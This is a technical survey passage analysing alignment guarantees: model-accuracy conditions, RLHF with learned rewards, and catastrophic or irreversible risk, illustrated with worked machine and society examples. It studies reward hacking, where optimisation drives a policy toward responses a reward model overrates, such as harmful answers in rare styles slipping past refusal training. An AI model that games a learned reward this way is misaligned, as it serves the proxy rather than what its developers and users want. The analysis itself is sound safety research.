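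### The cost of an accurate model

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition limits the KL divergence for every state and action, so an accurate average value is not enough. Suppose someone estimates a distribution over k outcomes from the frequencies in n independent samples. When p̂ is close to p, the divergence is approximately

KL(p‖p̂) ≈ ½ Σ (p(x) − p̂(x))²/p(x)

The frequency of outcome x has a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/n, so its term contributes (1 − p(x))/(2n) on average. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the average divergence is about

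(k − 1)/(2n)

With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the range of values, the limit on the divergence was 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Bringing the average divergence down to this limit takes four million samples for each state and action, for every possible outcome beyond the first. A worn machine has two possible outcomes when run, so the owner would need four million runs, about 800,000 of which would break a machine. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit for this one action, the owner would need about 15 million runs.

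In the process with a million states, if any state can follow any other, each of the ten million state-action pairs needs about 4 × 10¹² samples, or 4 × 10¹⁹ in total. The looser condition based on the simulation lemma reduces the total to about 10¹⁷. At γ = 0.99, the first total is 10,000 times as large and the second is 100 times as large.

Structure can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose each of the twenty features changes independently of the others, and its next value depends only on its current value and the action. The model then has only 400 probabilities, 20 for each feature. The features' divergences add up, so each can be at most a twentieth of the limit, which requires 80 million observations per probability. Every step gives one observation of each feature, so 1.6 billion steps are enough if they are evenly spread.

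The saving depends on the features actually being independent. Suppose two of them are power stations that each fail with probability 0.01 and always fail together because they share a cable. Under the best model that treats them as independent, the probability of a double failure is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The model's divergence is about 0.056, roughly 450,000 times the limit, and no amount of data reduces it.

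### Gaps in the model

The condition is a maximum over all states and actions, so a single untried action can violate it. The table still needs probabilities for that action, and the simplest method that Luo and colleagues describe gives every next state the same probability. If nobody has serviced a worn machine, the model gives each of the three states a probability of one third, although a serviced machine always becomes good. The divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1, which is almost nine million times the limit.

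R-max instead assumes that an untried action leaves the state unchanged. If that action is servicing a worn machine, the assumption gives the true outcome zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. R-max keeps its guarantee because it later tries such actions, but a planner that treats the model as finished lacks this protection.

Zero probabilities also arise for actions with many records. An event with a probability of one in ten million has about a 67% chance of not occurring in four million samples, and a model based on frequencies then gives it zero probability. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. With two outcomes, the event's estimated probability is then about 2.5 in ten million, and the divergence is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit. The objection that one overlooked event makes the divergence infinite is therefore weaker when all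 the possible outcomes are known, but nobody has a complete list of what could happen next in a society.

### Can a user verify the condition?

A natural test is to score the model's forecasts on new data by the average of the penalty −ln p̂. Users don't know what penalty a perfect model would receive, so they can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from the model's errors.

Suppose half of all worn machines have a visible crack. Those with a crack break with probability 0.4 when run, and the others never break. A model that doesn't use the crack and predicts a 0.2 probability of breaking for every worn machine receives an average penalty of 0.50. A perfect model would receive 0.34 here, but it would receive 0.50 if every worn machine really did break with probability 0.2. An owner with many records of both types can discover the error by comparing their breakdown rates, but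 only if the owner thinks to group the machines by whether they have a crack.

This kind of comparison needs repeated records of the same state and action. Li points out that in a large state space, a learner may never encounter the same state twice. With forty yes-or-no features and evenly spread states, it takes about 1.2 million steps before a repeated state is more likely than not. If a state and action occur only once, users can't tell from the record whether the outcome was certain or one of many possibilities. They can still check the model's accuracy on average, for instance whether events with a forecast probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. But they can't conclude from this that each distribution is accurate without an assumption about how similar states behave.

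### Easier problems and practical tests

Zhang and colleagues say that worst-case rates like these exaggerate the difficulty of typical problems, and they prove that their algorithm automatically does better in some favourable cases. If the process is almost deterministic, for instance, their bound is of order SAH²/ε, which is 10¹¹ episodes in the example instead of 10¹³. They also prove that this remaining term is unavoidable for a bound of this kind, and it is still proportional to the number of states.

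Large differences between actions can help more. If the best action in a state is better than another by a gap of Δ, distinguishing the two takes about 1/Δ² observations. Steier gives a bound that multiplies this number by the chance of reaching the state and adds up the results. The formula cannot be right for rare states. Suppose a learner reaches a state in one episode out of 100, and the gap there is 0.5. The formula adds only 0.04 episodes for this state, but making four observations there takes about 400 episodes. The learner can't ignore the state if the tolerance is 0.001, because a wrong choice there would reduce the average reward per episode by 0.005.

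The reply holds for learners that explore, at least in small finite processes. These learners can compute policy certificates during learning, and on an easy problem the certificates may become small long before the learner reaches the worst-case number of episodes. The reply does not help with Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition, which requires the same accuracy whether the gaps are large or small.

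For fixed logs, Steier proposes a coverage test that compares the logged states and actions with those in simulated runs of the candidate policy. Each record's weight is the estimated ratio between the frequencies of its state and action in the two sources. A log passes if, at every step, it is equivalent to at least 200 equally weighted records, 99% of the weights are at most 30, and few records have a large individual influence on the fitted values. Steier describes these thresholds as practical defaults. In the survey's illustration, 5,000 episodes of random behaviour in a small grid world fail the test, but adding 200 episodes near the candidate's path is enough for the log to pass.

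As printed, the test can miss a complete lack of coverage. Suppose the log follows 5,000 new machines for ten days each, the owner always ran them, and the candidate policy services worn machines. By the tenth day, about 670 of the machines are still good, and their records all have a weight of about 6. The log counts as about 670 records and passes all three parts of the test, although it contains no servicing. The test misses this gap because it computes weights and influence only for combinations of state and action that occur in the log. Computing influence scores for the candidate's own states and actions would reveal the gap. But those states and actions come from simulated runs, so if the model leaves out some accident, the test does not check whether the log covers the accident's consequences.

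Steier's other test checks whether a class of value functions fits the process. It fits the functions to part of the data and, on the rest, compares each prediction with the reward plus the predicted value of the observed next state. The class passes if the average squared difference is at most ε² at every step. This difference includes the randomness of the process, so even exact values can fail. For example, consider an owner who runs a worn machine and acts optimally afterwards, with γ = 0.9. The reward plus the discounted next value is 7.86 if the machine survives and 1 if it breaks. The average squared difference from the correct prediction is about 7.5, so the exact values fail at ε = 1.

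The test can also pass a function with serious errors. In a process without randomness, an error of 10 in one record out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, which is acceptable at ε = 0.1. Two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem of randomness, because the product of the two differences averages to the squared error of the prediction itself. A log of a large process rarely contains such pairs. A simulator can produce them, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

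## When the reward is learned as well

In the machine examples, the reward function was known. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for a good answer to a question, so developers of language models estimate the reward from human judgements. A policy can be near-optimal for the estimate but far from optimal for the reward people had in mind.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, the reference policy, writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Theorists usually treat a prompt as a state and a complete response as an action that ends the episode, so their analysis doesn't need transition probabilities.

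To get from choices to rewards, most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%.

### Near-optimal for the wrong reward

Suppose the learned reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most e for every state and action. The value of any policy then changes by at most e/(1 − γ). By the earlier argument for policies optimised in a model, a policy within ε of optimal for R̂ is within

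ε + 2e/(1 − γ)

of optimal for R. The horizon appears only once, because a wrong reward does not change which states follow. At γ = 0.9, reward errors of 0.05 cost at most 1 out of a possible 10, whereas transition errors of 0.05 can cost up to 6.2 under the tight form of the simulation lemma.

A stronger requirement is that R̂ never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a pair of rewards "hackable" if it fails this requirement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main result: if the available policies include a full range of random ones, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as R does, apart from trivial ones that rate all policies equally. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable. But hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy does well or badly,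 as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The formula above does limit the loss, but it requires a bound on the largest error, and training a reward model gives at best a low average error on the data.

### Safe data distributions

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a low average error is enough. They measure a policy's regret as its shortfall divided by the gap between the best and the worst policy, so it runs from 0 to 1. Let D be the distribution of the state-action pairs in the training data. D is safe, for an error ε and a permitted regret L, if every policy that is optimal for some R̂ with

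E_D[|R̂ − R|] ≤ ε × (range of R)

has regret below L. If D is not safe, some reward model has a low error on the data and an optimal policy with high regret, which Fluri and colleagues call an error-regret mismatch.

Suppose that 1% of the records in the machine example are of running a worn machine, and that the learned reward for doing so is 2.2 instead of 1. All other rewards are correct, so the average error is 0.012. But "always run" is optimal for the learned reward at γ = 0.9. Its regret starting from a good machine is 2.6/8.47, or 0.31, so the data are not safe for ε = 0.012 and L = 0.3.

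A PAC bound for supervised learning shows that the reward model's average error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ over the training sample. The failure probability δ comes from this bound, since the definition contains none. If D is safe, the policy's regret is below L with at least probability 1 − δ.

The first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives an explicit limit that is sufficient:

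ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × [(range of J)/(range of R)] × D_min × L

Here J is the value of a policy, so its range is the gap in value between the best and worst policies, and D_min is the probability of the rarest pair.

D_min appears because all of the error may be on the rarest pair. If the average error is at most ε times the range of R, the errors on all pairs add up to at most ε/D_min times that range. The discounted number of visits to a pair differs between two policies by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the errors. Dividing by the range of J gives the limit without the factor of √2. Fluri and colleagues prove that their limit is tight up to a factor of √2.

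With a million equally likely pairs and a permitted regret of 0.1, the error has to be below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1/√2, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the range of rewards, even in the most favourable case. In that case, one policy earns the highest reward at every step and another the lowest, so (1 − γ) × (range of J)/(range of R) equals 1. Without the √2 the limit is 10⁻⁷, and it cannot be looser in general. If a response that is worse than the best by 0.1 gets the same score as the best, the average error is 10⁻⁷ and the policy may choose that response every time.

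Ordinary testing would probably miss such an error, since a test set of 100,000 random pairs has a 90% chance of not containing the misjudged one. A bound on the largest error would be far easier to use, because errors just under 0.05 on every pair are small enough for the same regret. If people could rate each pair directly on a scale from 0 to 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 3,500 ratings per pair, or 3.5 billion in total, would be enough to achieve this with 95% confidence. Collecting that many ratings is expensive but imaginable for a million pairs, but rating every pair is not feasible for a language model, which can write vastly more than a million different responses to a single prompt.

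### Overrated actions that the data barely cover

In practice, the developers cannot choose ε to be as small as D requires. They train until the error stops falling. Fluri and colleagues show that, for a fixed ε, D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε in the data.

Let R̂ equal R everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where R̂ equals the highest reward that R ever gives. These pairs are so rare that the average error is below ε times the range of R. The bad policy earns the highest possible reward at every step under R̂, so it is optimal for R̂. Optimisation therefore leads the policy to the few pairs where the reward model is wrong.

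Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that developers train to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will hardly occur in the training data. A reward model can overrate answers in these rare styles with almost no increase in its average error. But regret is an average over prompts, so the chatbot has high regret in the theorem's sense only if dangerous requests are a substantial share of all prompts.

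No data distribution is safe if there are enough bad policies. Suppose at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data then add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less, and the construction applies to that policy. For example, if ε = 0.01, a hundred bad styles of answering are enough.

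For unpenalised optimisation, D is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. With one prompt and two possible answers, one good and one bad, the inequalities require D to give each answer a probability above ε. Too few examples of the good answer are as dangerous as too few of the bad one, because the reward model can then underrate the good answer. In larger problems the inequalities depend on the true reward, so users who don't know it cannot check them.

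### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

RLHF normally includes a safeguard. Developers maximise the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy π_ref, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(R̂(a)/β)

so a response that the reference policy almost never gives needs a very high score to become common.

Fluri and colleagues find that such penalties do not remove the problem. Their positive theorem guarantees only that, for a small enough ε, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy is not already the best under the penalised objective. Under their negative theorem, D is again unsafe if the probability it gives to the actions of a worst-case policy is below a threshold. The threshold is now ε/(1 + C) instead of ε, where C reflects how much extra reward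 it takes to overcome the penalty. A separate theorem, for RLHF with comparison data and the KL penalty, shows that data from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad response has a sufficiently low probability under that policy. Fluri and colleagues expect this to be common, because language models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

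The formula for π shows why the penalty can fail when a bad response is rare. Suppose a bad response has probability 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy, all other responses score 0, and β is 0.1. A score of 1.6 is enough to make the trained policy give the bad response 90% of the time. If its original probability is 10⁻⁹, the necessary score rises only to 2.3, while its contribution to the average error falls from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. The necessary score grows only logarithmically as the response becomes rarer, so the contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to the response's original probability.

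Clipping the scores to between 0 and 1 helps if the penalty is strong. No response can then become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the probability of the first bad response rises from 10⁻⁶ to at most 2.2%, but at β = 0.05 it can still reach 99.8%. A strong penalty also keeps good responses rare if the reference policy rarely gives them.

### Guarantees under coverage

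The positive theory of RLHF avoids these cases through assumptions about the data and the reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved an early finite-sample guarantee. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a linear function of d known features. Their method considers every reward function that is reasonably consistent with n comparisons, judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the best result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the comparisons, its shortfall is at most of the order of

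√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover the optimal policy.

Planners use the same pessimism for incomplete logs, and it is necessary here. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that simply maximises the best-fitting reward stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average, for every n above 1. A similar failure could occur if a hundred poor responses each appeared in one comparison, against a response whose reward is higher by 2. About 12 of them would win by luck, and the best-fitting reward for each of those would be as high as the model allows.

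Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extend the theory beyond linear rewards and explain why the KL penalty is too weak. Let C be the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over responses a from a policy π. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of s on responses from the reference policy, its average error on responses from π is at most s√C. For differences in reward, which are what comparisons reveal, this bound holds up to a constant factor. Suppose π gives, half the time, a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 6.2, but C is 250,000, so the average error can be 500 times s. They therefore add a penalty proportional to C, which is equivalent to penalizing the χ² divergence.

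Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a suitable β, the trained policy's shortfall is at most of the order of √(C/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of rewards and by the square root of a logarithm. C is now calculated for the comparison policy. The trained policy therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well, but it may perform much worse than an optimal policy that they don't cover.

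An example from the same paper shows the difference between the penalties. The reference policy gives answer A, which has reward ½, half the time, and answers B and C with probability 1/(2n) each. Either B or C has reward 1, and the reward model has to learn which. All other answers have reward 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither B nor C ever appears, so the data can't distinguish them. Suppose the reward model then wrongly assigns the reward of 1 to C. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives C 96% of the time, and its average reward is 0.02. With the additional penalty, the policy gives C only 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.497, almost as much as always giving A. With the KL penalty alone, even the best possible β leaves a shortfall of 0.03 against A, about ten times the shortfall with the additional penalty.

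Nobody knows how to find the ideal β from data, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Setting β without knowing its ideal value gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also prove guarantees for pessimistic methods under partial coverage. Like Huang and colleagues' guarantee, these assume that the model can represent the true reward.

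### Faster rates for the penalised objective

Other results measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, the true reward minus β times the KL divergence. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε for small ε, instead of the usual 1/ε², if the reference policy has good coverage and the learner can collect new feedback during training. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) determines the rate for a fixed data set, up to logarithmic factors. With S prompts, A responses and coverage coefficient C*, the shortfall is of order SAC*/(βn) under a strong penalty and √(SAC*/n) under a weak one. The data in this second paper are noisy ratings of single responses, which carry more information than comparisons.

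For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses each and C* = 2, keeping the shortfall to 0.01 takes on the order of 2 × 10⁹ ratings under a weak penalty and 2 × 10⁷ at β = 1. But with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 prevents any response from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the faster rate applies to policies that stay close to that one.

A policy can also have a small shortfall on the penalised objective and still lose a lot of reward. Suppose the best response earns 0.6 more reward than any other but has a probability of only 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives this response only 14% of the time. A learner that finds this policy exactly has zero shortfall on that objective, but on average it earns 0.52 less reward than it could.

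| Guarantee | Shortfall, up to constants and logarithms | Measured on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | √(d/n) × coverage coefficient | True reward | Comparisons |
| Huang and colleagues | √(C/n) × factor for the range of rewards | True reward | Comparisons |
| Ji and colleagues, strong penalty | SAC*/(βn) | Penalised reward | Ratings |
| Ji and colleagues, weak penalty | √(SAC*/n) | Penalised reward | Ratings |

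*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner that keeps collecting comparisons can follow its current estimate, without pessimism or deliberate exploration, and have total regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For fixed data sets, Ji and colleagues list a bound for greedy sampling with a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives a rate of 1/√n if the data cover the features of the responses well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats reward models that need not be linear.

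### When the preference model is wrong

The guarantees from comparisons also depend on how people choose. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, large differences in reward are hard to measure. A response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%. Huang and colleagues' error bound therefore contains a factor of e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest reward. Since the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by at least e¹⁶, about nine million. Huang and colleagues also prove that if choices follow no such model, a guarantee based only on coverage of the comparison policy is impossible.

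More data do not help when a single reward model is fitted to people with different preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 2 units and 40% prefer answer B by 10, and each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A wins 53% of all comparisons, so a single reward model scores it higher, even though B is better by 2.8 units on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. It finds that the ratio for RLHF can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility, while for the best method it grows only linearly. No method avoids the loss completely, because comparisons carry too little information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) similarly proves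 that every algorithm that learns from preferences gives severely suboptimal results in some cases.

In such cases, a PAC guarantee for RLHF may hold exactly as stated, however small the developers make ε, for a reward that is not the average of what users want.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Fluri and colleagues' negative results are about the worst case, because a single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that this should hold for reward learning too. It remains an open question how far the mismatch explains actual failures, such as prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its training. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

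That caution seems right. The construction needs a reward model that is wrong on exactly the pairs a bad policy visits, and a network that has learned to mark down harmful answers in fifty languages will probably mark them down in another. But optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. This can be a problem even for a mild form of optimisation that draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case where the shortfall grows in proportion to √N times the reward model's error.

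There is little theory yet for trained networks. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the regret of policies that use a neural reward model when the reward is a nonlinear function of a single combination of the inputs. Experiments suggest that the shift in responses makes policies noticeably worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during optimisation, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. This significantly improved the resulting policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new human judgements.

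## Rare and irreversible harm that the guarantee permits

A policy can cause a disaster even if the reward is exactly right and the guarantee holds. The tolerance ε limits only the expected shortfall, and a small chance of a terrible outcome can add less than ε to it.

### Disasters within the tolerance

A policy could act optimally except for a 10% chance that its first action leads to the worst possible state forever. Its shortfall would be a tenth of the gap between the best and worst values, and so at most a tenth of the range, which was the tolerance in the earlier examples of an AI system that governs a society. The policy would therefore count as probably approximately aligned despite having a 10% chance of immediately ruining the society.

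With discounting, the guarantee permits even more harm if the harm comes later. At γ = 0.9, a catastrophe certain to happen after 22 steps lowers a policy's value by less than a tenth of the range, because 0.9²² is 0.098. If decisions are yearly, a policy can lead to certain ruin in 22 years and stay within the tolerance. A policy with a 1.2% risk of ruin every year can also stay within it, although the chance of ruin within a century is about 70%.

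Averaging over people has a similar effect. If welfare is the average utility of ten million people, a policy that permanently reduces a million of them to the lowest utility and treats everyone else optimally also loses at most a tenth of the utility range.

The lower bound on utility limits how much weight a catastrophe can have. Suppose utility is 0.8 in a prosperous society, 0.7 in a poorer one and 0 in a ruined one. An optimal policy would accept a risk of ruin of up to 12.5% to avoid a certain and permanent decline from 0.8 to 0.7. Someone who considers that risk too high can give ruin a utility of −99, which lowers the acceptable risk to 0.1%. But if the highest utility is 1, this change also widens the range ΔU from 1 to 100. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's limit on the KL divergence is proportional to ε²/ΔU², so it becomes 10,000 times stricter for the same ε. If utility has no lower bound,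 no model can meet the condition.

The alternative is to shrink ε. Excluding an additional one-in-a-million chance of immediate ruin requires an ε of a millionth of the range or less, at least 100,000 times smaller than in the examples. At γ = 0.9, the KL limit falls from 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁷. The owner of the worn machine would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ runs to estimate its breakdown rate that accurately, or 10¹⁴ under the looser condition based on the simulation lemma. The planner's tree would need a depth of 173 instead of 64, which raises the number of simulator calls per decision from about 10⁷⁰⁹ to more than 10³⁶⁰⁰. For the million-state process that a learner can restart at will, the number of episodes rises from 10¹³ at a tolerance of 1% to 10²¹. The failure probability δ also has to be below one in a million, but lowering it adds far less to these requirements.

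Even with a tolerance of zero, the guarantee permits any risk that the optimal policy takes. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy runs the machine until it breaks.

### Different policies, same guarantee

Many policies can satisfy the same bound, so the guarantee doesn't determine how the system will behave. At γ = 0.9, the careful policy never breaks a machine. Another policy randomly runs a worn machine 30% of the time and services it otherwise. Its value is at most 0.9 below optimal from any state, so it meets a tolerance of 1. But it eventually breaks every machine, after 80 days on average.

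An owner who cares about this difference can add a constraint, such as requiring the chance of a breakdown within a year to be below 1%. The careful policy meets this constraint, while the other almost certainly breaks the machine within the year. A constraint prevents the planner from trading breakdowns for reward, but a learner has to find out which policies satisfy it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy constraints they are not given at the start. Both assume that the learner starts with a policy known to satisfy the constraints by some margin, that it observes the safety costs, and that somebody resets it periodically.

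Another option is to change the objective. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists several risk-sensitive criteria, such as limiting the variance of future reward, or maximising the lowest expected reward among all plausible models. One of them exponentiates the loss. An ordinary average treats a 10% chance of losing 10 the same as a certain loss of 1. If the planner instead minimises ln E[exp(loss)], the certain loss still counts as 1 but the gamble counts as 7.7. A near-optimality guarantee for this objective would exclude many more gambles, but it would have its own tolerance. The planner also still needs the probability of the rare disaster, which is the hardest part of the model to estimate.

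### An untried action

These examples concern a policy after training. During training, guarantees such as PAC-MDP limit the number of mistakes the learner makes, but a single mistake may be fatal.

Suppose action a is known to earn 0.5 at every step, and nobody has tried action b. In one possible world, b leads to a state that earns 1 forever, and in the other, to a state that earns 0 forever. At γ = 0.9, always choosing a is worth 5, while b is worth 10 in the first world and 0 in the second.

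The two worlds look the same to the learner until it tries b. If it first tries b after t steps, it loses 5(1 − γᵗ) in the first world, because it waited, and 5γᵗ in the second, because it tried. These losses add up to 5. They also add up to 5 on average if the learner chooses t at random, and if it never tries b, in which case γᵗ is replaced by 0. Every learner therefore loses at least 2.5 on average in one of the two worlds.

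*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an even simpler pair of worlds, where one of two actions leads to a trap and the worlds differ only in which action that is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

A bound on the number of mistakes forces a learner to risk the disaster. In the world where b is the prize, a learner that never tries b makes a mistake at every step, for any tolerance below 5. A learner that meets the bound in both worlds must therefore try b eventually. In the world where b is the disaster, trying b counts as a single mistake, because no policy can do better afterwards.

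Most theorems avoid the problem of irreversible harm by assumption. Some assume that the learner can get back from every state. Others assume that learning is divided into episodes, so a ruined process starts again. Still others compare the learner only with the best policy from the state it has reached, which makes a learner in a trap look successful. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to meet this last standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. She considers such assumptions unacceptable for spacecraft or surgery if a simulation can't reproduce all the relevant details of the real world.

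*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) reports experiments on learning without resets in which a method that planned whole trajectories to avoid irreversible states still often got permanently stuck early in learning.

### Learners that rule nothing out

Cohen and colleagues drop these assumptions. Their learner gets no restarts and has to allow for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They require only that it be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best value still achievable must tend to zero. This requirement is much weaker than a bound on regret, because a learner in a trap meets it automatically.

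Cohen and colleagues prove that such a learner will nevertheless, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that after some time it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with more than a negligible chance of success. A chess program could meet this condition harmlessly, but they argue that a capable system in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to meet it. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings the learner's value arbitrarily close to the maximum, since a learner with almost nothing to gain could stop exploring.

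The proof shows that the learner has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 99 times, in circumstances that keep recurring, and then stops. In some possible environment, the button has behaved exactly as it has in the real one so far, and everything else has too, but the hundredth press brings the maximum reward forever. A learner that never presses the button again cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second, it misses the maximum reward each time the circumstances recur, so its shortfall does not tend to zero. An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore press the button a hundredth time, and by the same argument it can never stop for good. If each press has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving n presses is at most 0.999ⁿ, which tends to zero.

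The argument assumes that a learner must succeed even in the environment where the hundredth press brings a very high reward. A Bayesian learner, which weighs each environment by its probability, may decide that this one is too unlikely to matter. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an action earns nothing at step 100, and the learner concludes that the chance of it ever earning a reward is at most 1 in 103. Trying it again would mean giving up a certain reward of 0.5, so the learner stops exploring. It is then no longer asymptotically optimal, but that seems an acceptable trade-off. The theorem is therefore better evidence against asymptotic optimality as a goal than against learning in dangerous environments.

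### Handing over the decision

A learner can also defer to an advisor when an action might be dangerous. In Kosoy's setting, the learner can delegate any step to the advisor and then observe the advisor's action and the result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and has at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

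This is enough to solve the problem of the untried action. Suppose that a sane advisor chooses b at least 5% of the time in the world where b is the prize, and never in the other world. A learner that starts with even odds can delegate 59 times, and if the advisor has not chosen b by then, the probability of the prize world is below 5%. If the advisor chooses b, the learner finds out that b is safe without taking the risk itself. The delay is too long to be useful at γ = 0.9, but it reduces the discounted return only slightly at γ = 0.999.

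Kosoy's algorithm applies this idea to a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the process and the advisor. It repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Such an action is safe because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the algorithm delegates to the advisor. It also removes hypotheses that have become very improbable, which lets it delegate less often but leaves a small risk of removing the true one.

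The regret, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Making the effective horizon 10,000 times as long therefore cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and multiplies the number of delegations by ten. The learner can do better than its advisor, because it approaches the optimum even if the advisor rarely acts optimally.

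The bound is very loose for realistic horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor that acts optimally at least 10% of the time, the bound on regret would fall to 10% only at an effective horizon of about 280 billion steps, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1. The algorithm must also be set up in advance for one discount factor.

Cohen and colleagues' own learner, Mentee, works without a finite list of hypotheses. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that its chance of deferring tends to zero and that, in the limit, its value is at least the mentor's. In their experiment, agents moved around a grid of 100 cells, some with rewards and others with permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more than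 both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. However, Mentee may still misjudge a situation and enter a trap when it acts on its own, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is safe.

### Keeping the total risk small

Plaut, Zhu and Russell bound the risk of catastrophe directly. In each of T rounds, their learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

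Small risks accumulate over many rounds, like the failures of a planner that draws fresh samples for every decision, so a low average risk is not enough here. The aim is for total regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of those rounds.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the learner has to apply them to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this adds little risk. Under their assumption, using the mentor's action for one input on a second input lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the inputs, compared with the action the mentor would take on the second input.

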